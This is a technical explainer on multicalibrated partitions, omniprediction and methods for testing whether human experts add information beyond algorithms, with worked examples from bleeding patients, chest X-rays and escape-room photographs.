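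This argument works only if F contains every rescaled and shifted version of its models, because v + ηh(X) must also be in F. Globus-Harris and colleagues list regression trees among the classes that meet this condition, but Alur and colleagues write that trees of depth five do not. Rescaling and shifting a tree changes only the numbers at the ends of its branches, not its depth, so shallow trees qualify as long as those numbers may lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

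The α in LSBoost is also less strict than it looks, because it limits the average square of c over the level sets. Setting α to 0.01 allows a typical c of 0.1, which is large when a covariance cannot exceed 0.25. Lowering a typical c to 0.01 requires an α of 0.0001, which raises the maximum number of rounds from 200 to 20,000. LSBoost may need fewer rounds than that, but the number of rounding steps, m, also rises to 20,000, and few hospitals have enough patients to fill that many level sets.

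In practice, analysts compromise. For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues let the algorithm update a level set only if it had at least 50 patients, then merged the forecasts into bands 0.1 wide. If the forecasts are calibrated, merging them this way adds at most 0.025 to any covariance. The researchers acknowledge that they may not be able to verify that their groups satisfy the definition. They use the theory to guide their choice of groups, then measure directly how well the physicians do in each.

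### Multicalibration and its relatives

The idea behind these groups began as a standard of fairness called multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying, equal to the community's average. These forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen class of computations can identify, including subgroups that overlap or have nothing to do with race or sex.

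Limiting the demand to a class of computations makes it reasonable. After the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find some set of people who did better than predicted, perhaps because the lender neglected them or perhaps because they were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the lender responsible only for sets that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. Alur and colleagues use the same boundary to divide work between the algorithm, which handles the distinctions inside it, and a person, who may be able to handle those outside it.

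Gopalan and colleagues later introduced the version with covariances and partitions, extending the idea from subgroups to functions that can take any value. For yes/no functions, their definition agrees with the original one. Multicalibration is a property of a model's forecasts, which must approximately match average outcomes, while a multicalibrated partition only sorts cases into groups. The partition contains no forecasts, although each group's average outcome is an obvious one to use. *HappyMap* (2023) shows how to convert a multicalibrated model into a multicalibrated partition, with some increase in the tolerance.

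#### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) has a similar name but is about telling real outcomes from simulated ones, not telling two patients apart. Tossing a coin weighted by the model's forecast simulates a patient's outcome. A medical board, for example, might receive patient files with either the real five-year outcomes or the simulated ones. The model passes if every test in a given class gives a positive result almost equally often on the two kinds of file.

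Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for the board. At the first level, it sees only the patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the forecasts for those patients. At the third, it can query the model about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the model's code. The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome in each subgroup. The second is equivalent to multicalibration, a stronger condition.

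In the two-input example, a model that always predicts 0.5 simulates outcomes by tossing a fair coin. If a board compares outcomes with only X₁ or only X₂, it can't tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. If it looks at both inputs together, it will notice that real outcomes always fit the pattern, while simulated ones fit it half the time.

Dwork and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which every outcome is fixed in advance but no efficient procedure can find the pattern. Anyone with limited computing power can then do no better than forecast 0.5 for everyone. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that if a model's error is still large after it has been minimized, the outcomes could be truly random or the pattern could be too complex for the model class. If an expert predicts better than the models within a group,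 that is evidence that the outcomes there are not entirely random.

#### Omniprediction

People who use the same forecast may face different losses when they act on it. In Gopalan and Hu's example of a rain forecast, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one has a loss of 0.9, so carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone planning an outdoor party would choose another cut-off. An omnipredictor for a class of models is a single forecast that works for a family of such losses. For each loss, applying a fixed rule to the forecast gives a result almost as good as that of the best model in the class for that loss.

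Gopalan and colleagues prove that the group averages of a multicalibrated partition are an omnipredictor for convex losses, provided the losses do not change too abruptly. (A loss is convex if averaging several forecasts for the same outcome never makes the expected loss worse.) Take any rival model in the class, and consider a single group:

1. Replace the rival's forecasts with two numbers: their average among cases where Y is 1 and their average among cases where Y is 0. Convexity ensures that this does not increase the loss.
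2. Because the rival has almost no covariance with Y in the group, both numbers must be close to its overall average there, except where one outcome is so rare that it hardly affects the total. Replacing both with that one average therefore costs little.
3. The best single number for the group depends only on the share of its cases where Y is 1, which is exactly what the group average gives.

So a hospital that later decides a missed bleed is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary admission does not have to regroup its patients. Alur and colleagues extend the special case of squared error to outcomes between 0 and 1. Their guarantee that an expert's judgment can improve on every model in F builds on this result.

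Gopalan and colleagues also prove that the result can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that apply a cut-off to the models in the class. The two-input example illustrates the second case. The group average of 0.5 is as good as any linear function, but a yes/no decision based on it is wrong half the time, while the rule with a cut-off at X₁ + X₂ = 1 is wrong only a quarter of the time.

An omnipredictor's level sets are not always indistinguishable groups. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026), by Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, proves that moving an omnipredictor's forecasts closer to the true probabilities always leaves it an omnipredictor, even if the change affects only some of the cases. In the two-input example, we can start with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone and raise it to 1 for the case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, where Y is 1. The new forecasts are at least as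 good for every loss. But they average 0.625 while the outcome averages 0.5, and the three cases still at 0.5 no longer form an indistinguishable group. Their outcomes are 0, 1 and 0, and among them X₁ has a covariance of −1/9 with Y.

Omnipredictors are easier to obtain than multicalibrated predictors. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) derives omniprediction from multiaccuracy and a weak form of calibration that checks forecasts only above or below each cut-off. Casacuberta and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof by Gibbs and Tibshirani that multicalibration requires strictly more data than omniprediction under the usual measure of calibration error. An omnipredictor is enough for an organization that only wants good forecasts for several purposes, but one that wants to know where human judgment might help still has to check the groups directly.

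### Where the definition is weak

Covariance detects only straight-line association. Suppose a model's forecast is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and Y is 1 exactly when the forecast is 0.5. The forecast determines the outcome, but the two have a covariance of zero, so the group counts as indistinguishable for this model. This cannot happen with a model whose output is only yes or no, because its covariance with Y is zero only if the cases it flags have the same average outcome as the rest. One remedy is to add yes/no versions of each model to F, using several cut-offs, but this makes F larger and the groups harder to find.

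A more serious problem is that the same F can have several multicalibrated partitions. In the two-input example with linear functions, the single group of four cases is one such partition. Splitting the cases by the value of Y gives another, since no function can covary with an outcome that is constant within each group. LSBoost can reach either partition, depending on its starting forecast. If it starts with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, no linear function improves on that, and it stops with one group. If it starts with X₁ as the forecast, it has two level sets. Y equals X₂ where X₁ is 0, and 1 − X₂ where X₁ is 1. Both are linear, so the forecasts are perfect after one round, even though this starting forecast has a higher mean squared error than the first (0.5 compared with 0.25).

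The choice between these partitions determines whether a person appears to add anything. Someone who has noticed the pattern is very informative within the single group but adds nothing within the other two, where the outcome is already certain. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that partitions are not always unique and offer no guidance on choosing among them. A sensible precaution would be to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the partition whose group averages best predict new cases. That partition is a harder test of whether an expert adds information.

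Finding these groups can also be computationally hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding multicalibrated forecasts for a class is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the standard problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing whenever the class contains one that does reasonably well. For linear functions under squared error, LSBoost's step 3 is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. For a large neural network, nobody can be sure that training has found the best model. LSBoost may therefore stop because no better network exists or because training failed to find one. In the second case, the groups are indistinguishable only with that training procedure.

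Finally, the analyst chooses F, and a weak class makes human judgment look better. Even a very large class can be weak. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that if F consisted of a very large number of randomly chosen subsets of cases, a constant forecast would still be approximately multicalibrated for it. They prove that multicalibration guarantees the best possible forecast from X if and only if, in every set of cases where the average outcome varies with X, some model in F does better than the best constant. Linear functions fail this condition on the four cases of the two-input example.

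Alur and colleagues suggest two ways to choose F. It can be the models that an organization could realistically deploy, given its data, its computers and any need for interpretable models. An expert who is informative within the groups is then worth consulting, whether or not the expert has side information. Alternatively, F can stand for everything that a person with limited powers of reasoning could work out from X. An informative expert must then know something that is not in X. This conclusion is much stronger, but it requires a class so rich that no known method can search it efficiently.

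## Combining the expert's judgment with the model inside each group

Once a hospital has sorted its past patients into indistinguishable groups, it can add the physicians' judgment with one short formula per group. No model in F predicts much within a group, so the formula can leave out the inputs and use only the expert's prediction. Alur and colleagues describe the method as follows:

1. Take past cases with their inputs, expert predictions and outcomes, and sort them into the groups of a multicalibrated partition.
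2. In each group, fit a formula that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's prediction Ŷ alone.
3. For a new case, use the inputs to find its group, ask the expert for a prediction, and put that prediction into the group's formula.

The simplest choice for step 2 is linear regression, which finds the numbers γ and β that give γ + βŶ the lowest mean squared error in the group. Suppose half of the patients in a group have an adverse outcome, and a physician predicts one for half of the group and is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 patients:

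| Physician's prediction | Adverse outcome | No adverse outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 35 | 15 |
| No | 15 | 35 |

The regression formula is 0.3 + 0.4Ŷ, which gives a forecast of 0.7 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. Its mean squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. Using the physician's answers directly as forecasts of 1 and 0 would give an error of 0.30, which is worse than ignoring the physician. The answers contain useful information but are far too extreme as forecasts, and the regression corrects for that.

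### The guarantee

The main result of Alur and colleagues, their Theorem 4.1, compares this regression with every model in F. For any group k in the partition and any model f in F,

E_k[(Y − γ_k − β_kŶ)²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α.

E_k and Cov_k are the average and the covariance over the cases in group k. In words, the regression's average squared error in group k is lower than that of any model in F by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, minus 2α. The proof has three steps.

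First, no model in F can do much better than the group's average outcome. If we forecast that average for everyone, the mean squared error is the variance of Y in the group. For any model f, expanding the square gives

E_k[(Y − f(X))²] = Var_k(Y) + Var_k(f(X)) + (average of Y − average of f(X))² − 2 Cov_k(f(X), Y).

The second and third terms cannot be negative, and the covariance is at most α, so the model's error is at least Var_k(Y) − 2α. Alur and colleagues reach the same bound by adapting the proof for omnipredictors, which gave 4α for squared error.

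Second, the regression does better than the group average whenever Ŷ and Y have nonzero covariance within the group. Adding β(Ŷ − average of Ŷ) to the group average changes the squared error by β² Var_k(Ŷ) − 2β Cov_k(Y, Ŷ). The best slope is β = Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)/Var_k(Ŷ), which lowers the squared error by Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)²/Var_k(Ŷ).

Third, a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Dividing by this variance multiplies by at least 4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)².

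In the example, the physician correctly says yes for 35% of patients. If the answers had no relation to the outcomes, this figure would be 25%, so the covariance is 0.10. The reduction is therefore 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which matches the drop in error from 0.25 to 0.21. With α = 0.01, the best model in F has an error of at least 0.23 in this group, so the regression's error is lower by at least 0.02. With α = 0.02 or more, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

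The sign of the covariance does not matter. A physician who was wrong 70% of the time would be just as useful, because the slope would be −0.4. If the covariance is zero, the slope is zero and the formula returns the group average. The guarantee also holds for each group separately, so the regression keeps its advantage even over a method that picks a separate model from F for each group.

The term 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² is a lower bound on the benefit and can greatly understate it. Suppose the physician answers 0.55 for yes and 0.45 for no. The covariance falls to 0.01 and the guaranteed reduction to 0.0004, but the actual reduction is still 0.04 because the regression uses a slope ten times as steep. Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² / Var_k(Ŷ), computed from data, is a better estimate of the benefit.

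### Probabilities, notes and adjustments

A yes or no does not show how sure the physician was. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how losing this information affects a combined forecast. In the paper's setup, a person has a private probability for each possible answer but gives only one answer, which the researchers treat as a random draw from those probabilities. A second model combines this answer with the algorithm's forecast. The researchers prove that under mild conditions even the best such combination is not calibrated within the groups of cases that the person can tell apart. In a simulation where the person and the algorithm used unrelated information, the average calibration error was 0.14 across the person's groups and zero across the algorithm's. The combination still benefits from what the person knows, but it gives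 the same forecast after a confident yes as after a hesitant one.

One remedy is to ask the expert for a probability, though the best formula for turning probabilities into forecasts may then be a curve instead of a straight line. Alur and colleagues show that if a formula's squared error is within a small amount η of that of the best possible function of Ŷ, their guarantee still holds with 2α + η in place of 2α.

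Physicians also write notes, which may say much more than a number. Let H be the expert's feedback in any form, including free text, and let g be a model that turns H into a forecast between 0 and 1. Corollary 4.2 in the same paper requires that no rescaling or shifting of g(H) lower its squared error in the group by more than η. Then, for every model f in F,

E_k[(Y − g(H))²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, g(H))² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α + η.

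A calibrated g meets the requirement with η = 0. One can fix any other g by regressing Y on g(H), as the method does with Ŷ.

This minimum is especially loose for calibrated forecasts. If g turns the notes into a forecast of 0.7 for half of the patients and 0.3 for the other half, and both forecasts are correct on average, their covariance with Y is 0.04. The corollary then guarantees a reduction of at least 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064, but the actual reduction is 0.04, as before.

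If a neural network improves the forecast by reading the physician's notes, the improvement may not come from the physician's judgment. Notes often repeat inputs such as the hemoglobin reading, and the network might find a pattern in those inputs that F lacks. Running the same network on the inputs alone would help to separate this effect from the contribution of the physician's judgment.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* takes the expert's forecast as given, but *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. In its theoretical models, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast directly when people's answers contain random error. In the coin example, the ideal adjustment is U, with no mistake about X to correct. A direct forecast may still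 vary within an indistinguishable group because of inputs that hardly help there, which raises the variance of Ŷ without raising its covariance with Y and so reduces the benefit. But to suggest an adjustment, the expert has to know which information the algorithm already uses.

### Can a model in F explain what the expert knows?

A large covariance can also show that the expert's signal is not one that a single model in F already contains. Suppose every model in F answers only yes or no. A model explains the expert's signal in a group if Ŷ and Y are independent among the cases that get the same answer from the model. Theorem 4.3 of Alur and colleagues states that if F contains such a model, then

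|Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)| ≤ √(α/2).

A covariance above this limit therefore proves that no single model in F explains the signal. In the example, the covariance of 0.10 is above the limit if α is below 0.02. Theorem 4.1 guarantees an improvement above the same limit, because 4 Cov² is greater than 2α exactly when the covariance is greater than √(α/2).

The proof splits the covariance between Y and Ŷ into two parts. The first is the covariance among cases that get the same answer from the model, which is zero by assumption. The second comes from differences between the cases the model flags and the rest. Those differences must be small because the model's answers have almost no covariance with Y.

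The limit can be much tighter when a yes/no model explains the signal. The expert's covariance with Y then equals the model's covariance with Y times the difference between the expert's average prediction for the cases the model flags and for the rest. The model's covariance is at most α and the difference is at most 1, so the expert's covariance is also at most α. An α below 0.10 is then enough for the example.

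The restriction to yes/no models is necessary. The earlier model that forecasts 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often has no covariance with Y, although Y is 1 exactly when the forecast is 0.5. An expert who always knew Y would have a covariance with Y of about 0.22, far above the limit, even though this model explains the signal completely.

The certificate also covers only one model at a time. In the two-input example, where Y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, suppose F contains only two rules, one that flags cases with X₁ = 1 and another that flags cases with X₂ = 1. A person who has noticed the pattern exceeds the limit, and neither rule alone explains this person's signal, but the two rules' outputs together determine Y. In their companion paper on the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues write that a large covariance shows that "no subset of algorithmic predictors" can fully explain the expert's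 information. The theorem does not support that claim if models in the subset can be combined on the same case.

### What the guarantee depends on

Both theorems compare the expert only with F, and F can contain a model without containing the better forecasts that could be derived from it. Suppose F contains a model that forecasts 0.52 for every patient in the group who will have an adverse outcome and 0.48 for everyone else. Its covariance with Y is only 0.01, so the group can count as indistinguishable with α = 0.01. The model's squared error is 0.23, and the regression on the physician's answers has a lower error of 0.21, as the theorem guarantees. But stretching the model's forecasts to 1 and 0 would predict every outcome correctly without the physician. Including stretched versions of each model in F prevents this problem, which is another reason for the similar requirement in LSBoost.

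#### Joint data

The regression needs cases that have both the algorithm's forecast and the expert's judgment, but many organizations have these records for different cases. Nalisnick and colleagues analyze a method by Kerrigan and co-authors for combining such separate records. The method uses one data set to fit the algorithm and another to count how often the expert gives each answer for each true outcome, then combines the two with Bayes' rule. It assumes that, among cases with the same true outcome, the expert's answer is unrelated to the algorithm's forecast.

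This assumption fails when both rely on the same information. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3, and a physician says yes exactly when the forecast is 0.7. The physician is right 70% of the time but adds no information, so the correct forecast after a yes is still 0.7. Applying Bayes' rule under the assumption counts the yes as new evidence and raises the forecast to 0.84.

Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this double counting when they combined an image classifier with labels from 145 people. They varied how well the classifier's probabilities were calibrated, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. The best-calibrated classifier did give the best combination in a test that used photographs of skin lesions and a simulated human who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Merging separate records is therefore safest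 when the two sources of information are known to be different, and joint data are needed to establish that.

#### A stable population

The theorems also assume that new cases and the expert's behavior resemble those of the past. Suppose the physician in the example becomes more cautious after a lawsuit and says yes to a random half of the patients who would previously have received a no. The old formula gives these patients a forecast of 0.7, although only 30% of them have an adverse outcome. The overall squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.25, which eliminates the entire benefit, even though neither the patients nor the physician's knowledge has changed. Fitting the formula again would restore only about a third of the benefit, because a yes now carries less information about a patient's risk.

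#### Enough cases in each group

The theorems describe averages over an unlimited population, but a hospital has to estimate γ and β from its own records. Alur and colleagues bound the resulting error, even for complicated formulas such as neural networks that read notes. The bound has one term for how easily the formulas can fit noise and another for chance variation. To keep the chance-variation term below 0.02 with 95% probability, a group would need about 120,000 past cases. The bleeding study had 2,893 patients to learn from, or about 400 per group.

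This bound is far too pessimistic for a regression that estimates only two numbers. By the usual approximation, estimating them from 400 cases adds about 0.001 to the squared error in the example, which is small compared with the benefit of 0.04. Confirming that the benefit is real requires new cases. For the physician who is right 70% of the time, the average benefit reaches twice its standard error after 84 new cases. For a physician who is right 60% of the time, the benefit is only 0.01, and it takes 384 new cases.

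Alur and colleagues applied this to the bleeding patients, fitting a regression in each of the seven groups and testing the formulas on 724 other patients. The mean squared error was 0.136 with the physicians' decisions and 0.144 with the group averages alone. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped widely (0.121 to 0.154 and 0.128 to 0.161), and the researchers concluded that the physicians' judgment did not significantly improve squared error overall. Both errors come from the same patients, so an interval for the difference between them would have been a more sensitive test.

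This is consistent with the very strong evidence from ExpertTest that the physicians knew something extra. Physicians admitted most patients, so their decisions rarely distinguished between similar patients. In the highest-risk group, they admitted every patient in the test data, so their decisions could not improve the forecast there. Probability estimates from the physicians might have revealed more of what they knew.

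The researchers also used the same 2,893 patients to find the groups and to fit the regressions, although their general bound assumes that the groups were chosen independently of those data. This reuse doesn't bias the reported errors, which were measured on the other 724 patients. But a hospital that wanted the bound to apply would have to split its records again, leaving fewer cases for each step.

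### Why not train one model on everything?

An analyst could reasonably skip the groups and train a single model on X and Ŷ together. Alur and colleagues describe testing whether Ŷ adds to an algorithm's predictions as a form of feature selection, which means choosing the inputs a model should use. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the single model is at least as accurate as the regressions within groups, because a case's group is a function of X. In the coin example, an ordinary regression on X and Ŷ gives 2X + Ŷ, which predicts perfectly.

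With limited data, the result depends on the model. Take two groups of equal size, each with a 50% rate of adverse outcomes. The physician says yes to half of each group, and is right 70% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. A linear model with a single coefficient for Ŷ has to compromise between them:

| Method | Error in first group | Error in second group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
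| Group average only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One coefficient for Ŷ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Separate formula in each group | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The single coefficient captures half the benefit and makes forecasts worse in the second group. A tree or a neural network could learn that the physician's answers matter only in the first group, but it would have to pick out this pattern from all the other possible interactions between Ŷ and the inputs. The partition reduces the search to one slope per group.

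The main advantage of the partition is that the hospital knows in advance which groups to ask a physician about. A case's group depends only on its inputs, so the hospital can look up the group's slope before a physician has seen the patient. In the table, it could skip the physician for the entire second group without losing accuracy. A single model trained on X and Ŷ can't make a forecast for any patient without the physician's answer, even when that answer will hardly change the forecast.

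One could get similar guidance by training two models, one with Ŷ and one without, and comparing their errors for different kinds of patients. But someone would have to decide which kinds to compare, and with enough candidates, some would show a large difference by chance. A multicalibrated partition provides a short list of groups within which the models in F can add little to the forecast. If the single model is more accurate, the hospital can still use it for forecasts and use the partition to decide when to call a physician.

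## Missing inputs and unlearned patterns: X-rays and photographs

A physician whose judgment improves the forecasts within an indistinguishable group may be using a missing input, which is a fact that is not in X, such as a patient's use of blood thinners. The physician may instead be using an unlearned pattern, which is something in X that no model in F has learned to use, such as a faint line on an X-ray. The regression on the expert's predictions works equally well in either case, but the difference matters when a hospital replaces its models. A model with more training or from a richer class can learn the pattern, but no model can use a missing input until someone records it.

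The covariance that measures the expert's contribution in group k splits in the same way:

Cov_k(Y, Ŷ) = E_k[Cov(Y, Ŷ | X)] + Cov_k(E[Y | X], E[Ŷ | X]).

The term E_k[Cov(Y, Ŷ | X)] is the average covariance among cases with identical inputs, and it is zero unless the expert has side information. The other term is positive when the expert tends to give higher predictions to inputs with higher average outcomes, which the expert can do using X alone. The expert's covariance came entirely from side information in the coin example and entirely from X in the two-input example.

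Many experts will both know facts missing from the inputs and see patterns the models have not learned. Suppose half of the patients in a group have a faint line on their X-ray that no model in F can use. Independently, half have had recent surgery, which the X-ray does not show. The risk of a collapsed lung is 30% with neither, 50% with one and 70% with both. The models can do no better than forecast 0.5 for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while a physician who knows both facts can reach 0.23. If a new model learns to use the line, its error falls to 0.24 and the physician's advantage halves. Further training on the same X-rays cannot remove the other half, but adding each patient's surgical history to X would.

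An experimenter can separate the two kinds of advantage by controlling what the person sees. If the person sees only X, the algorithm's inputs, anything they contribute must come from an unlearned pattern rather than a missing input.

### Eight X-ray models and three radiologists

Alur and colleagues ran such a test on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. For F, they used eight models from a public competition, which *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) had already compared with radiologists. The models were trained on 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, and the test used 500 other X-rays. Five radiologists labeled each test image, and their majority vote counts as the truth. Three other radiologists read the same images for comparison, without any other information about the patients.

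Overall, the models and the radiologists did about equally well. The correlation between yes/no predictions and the labels is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for uninformative ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that it averaged 0.587 for the models and 0.548 for the radiologists, a difference that chance could easily explain. On 420 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, on average across five conditions, five of the eight models did significantly better than radiologists and none did significantly worse.

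Alur and colleagues then clustered the 500 images by the models' answers. In a cluster of 148, all eight models predicted atelectasis for every patient, so their answers could not separate any of these patients from the others. The published rates for the three radiologists imply that 106 of the 148 were positive and 42 negative:

| Predictions from | Positives identified (of 106) | Negatives identified (of 42) | Total correct | Correlation with label | Squared error after regression |
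| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model | 106 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 106 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 (84.0%) | 18 (42.9%) | 107 | 0.28 | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 (72.6%) | 20 (47.6%) | 97 | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 (93.4%) | 8 (19.0%) | 107 | 0.19 | 0.196 |

With 148 patients, someone whose answers had no relation to the labels would get a correlation between −0.16 and 0.16 about 95% of the time. Radiologist 1's correlation is well outside that range, and the other two radiologists' correlations are slightly outside it.

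But radiologist 1 was right about 107 patients, only one more than each model. Radiologist 1 answered no for 35 patients. A hospital that followed these answers would correct 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs that the models had caught.

The regression instead turns each answer into a probability. In the whole group, 72% of patients are positive. The figure is 79% when radiologist 1 says yes and 49% when radiologist 1 says no. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and it barely improves when the forecast drops from 72% to 49%, because about half of those patients are positive. Squared error also depends on how far each forecast is from the outcome, and it falls from 0.203 to 0.187. Theorem 4.1 guarantees a reduction of at least 0.012 here, and the actual reduction is 0.016.

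Whether the better forecast is useful depends on the decision. If missing a collapsed lung is twice as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of a collapsed lung is above one-third, and radiologist 1's answer would not change anyone's treatment. But suppose the hospital can give a second scan to 35 of the 148 patients. If it scanned the patients for whom radiologist 1 said no, it would find 18 of the 42 false alarms, compared with about 10 if it chose patients at random.

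Radiologist 2 was right less often than the models, yet helps the regression about as much as radiologist 3.

### The choice of group

Alur and colleagues write that the radiologists outperform all eight models in this group. Performance here is measured by correlation, and the clustering looks for groups in which the models' answers do not vary. The models were therefore bound to score zero, and anyone with any information would outperform them. If the group were instead the images that all three radiologists called positive, each radiologist would score zero and any informative model would outperform them. The result is fair evidence that the radiologists add information in this group, because neither their readings nor the labels influenced the choice of group. It is weaker evidence that they are better than the models at diagnosing the group's patients.

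The yes/no answers also leave out some of the information in the models' scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that these models scored a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 88% of the time. The yes/no answers come from applying a cut-off to those scores. The 148 patients all scored above it, but some may have been barely above it and others far above. If the lower scores belong mostly to the 42 negatives, the scores already contained some of what the radiologists saw, and the cut-off discarded it. Running the same regression on the scores would show how much of the radiologists' contribution remains.

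Agreement among eight models may also seem like stronger evidence than it is. Alur and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and all eight learned from the same collection of X-rays. All eight predicted yes for this group, and they were wrong for 28% of it. Someone who learned to read X-rays differently is more likely to catch an error that the models share.

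The pattern was similar for two of the study's other four conditions, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (consolidation). For each, at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. For an enlarged heart and for fluid within the lungs, the results were in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

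### Radiologists as the standard of truth

The labels in this study record what most of five radiologists thought they saw, and the five often disagreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, sorted the same 500 images by how the five had voted on atelectasis. They also tested newer general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, asking each whether the patient had the condition:

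| Vote of the five | Images | Labeled positive | Three radiologists, average accuracy | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 230 | 32 | 91% | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| 4 to 1 | 140 | 56 | 73% | 74% | 67% | 63% |
| 3 to 2 | 130 | 65 | 60% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| All | 500 | 153 | 78% | 77% | 73% | 69% |

Elangovan and colleagues explain the radiologists' scores with a simple model. If 60% of radiologists would call an image positive, another radiologist has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, however skilled they are. So on images with a 3-to-2 vote, even an expert will look little better than someone guessing at random.

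Only 32 of the 500 images received a unanimous positive vote, so one or two of the five radiologists voted no on at least 74 of the 106 positives in the group of 148. A test radiologist who "missed" one of these may have made a mistake or may have reasonably read an ambiguous image as negative.

Random disagreement of this kind weakens everyone's correlation with the labels, so it cannot have created the radiologists' advantage, but shared habits could have. Suppose radiologists learn to dismiss a certain shadow that does in fact indicate a collapsed lung. The five who set the labels would mark those images negative, the test radiologists would agree with them, and models that correctly flagged the shadow would be marked wrong. Because the labels come from radiologists reading the same X-rays, the study measures how well three radiologists predict the opinion of five others. An independent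 standard, such as a CT scan taken soon afterward, would show whether shared habits created the advantage.

The three radiologists' knowledge came from the image, whether it reflected a real sign of disease or a professional convention. Their advantage therefore came from a pattern the model had not learned, which a better model might learn. Alur and colleagues describe this advantage as a lower bound on what radiologists could add, since a physician who can examine the patient has more information. That is plausible as long as the extra information helps more often than it misleads.

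### Guessing who escaped the room

In another experiment, people had information that the models lacked. For *Algorithmic and human prediction of success in human collaboration from visual features* (2021), Saveski, Awad and colleagues collected 43,113 photographs of groups that had just played an escape game, in which players have an hour to solve puzzles and get out of a locked room. About 42% of the groups had succeeded. Before asking people to guess the result, the researchers blurred the signs that the groups held up, such as "winners!" or "losers," but left faces and body posture visible.

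The models used software measurements of the faces in each photograph, summarized as features such as the number of people, their estimated ages, how much they smiled and whether they wore glasses. They did not receive the photographs themselves. On 1,000 test photographs, people with no practice were right 58% of the time. Those who had first seen 12 examples with the answers were right 67% of the time, and the best model reached about 72%.

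Saveski and colleagues found that for 37% of the photographs, either the trained person or the best model was right, but not both. They take this as a reason to look for ways of combining the two. But disagreement alone is not evidence that people have information beyond what the model uses. Guesses made by tossing a coin would differ from the model's predictions of whether a group escaped in half of all cases, and someone who always knew whether to believe the coin or the model would be right 86% of the time.

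Alur and colleagues tested that directly on 860 of the photographs. They described each by 33 features (the original study counts 30) and took F to be all regression trees of depth up to five. The model they built with LSBoost was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of four groups of people. Yet the guesses of all four groups, including the one with no practice, were correlated with the result within every level set that contained test photographs.

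There were only three such level sets, with 259, 309 and 292 photographs. Judging by their numbering, every forecast for the test photographs was either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Calibrated forecasts that extreme would be wrong at most 10% of the time, but these were wrong 28% of the time. The model had probably overfitted its training photographs. If so, a level set might be indistinguishable in the training data, yet a tree could still find differences among new photographs in it. People may have been correcting errors that a less overfitted model with the same features would not have made.

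A simpler analysis in the same paper is less exposed to this problem. It groups the photographs by the predictions of the five models from the original study. All five models predicted an escape for 189 photographs. For these, people's guesses added considerable information, mostly by identifying groups that had failed to escape. People and models did about equally well on the other 671. As with the X-rays, the models' scores might have distinguished between some of the 189.

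It is unclear what people noticed. They said they relied mostly on smiles, but the models could also use smiles, and smiling groups misled both people and models. Posture probably gave people extra information, and they may be able to tell a happy smile from a polite one. Winners also held a sign showing their time, so an extra blurred rectangle may have given some of them away, although the researchers say they removed all such clues.

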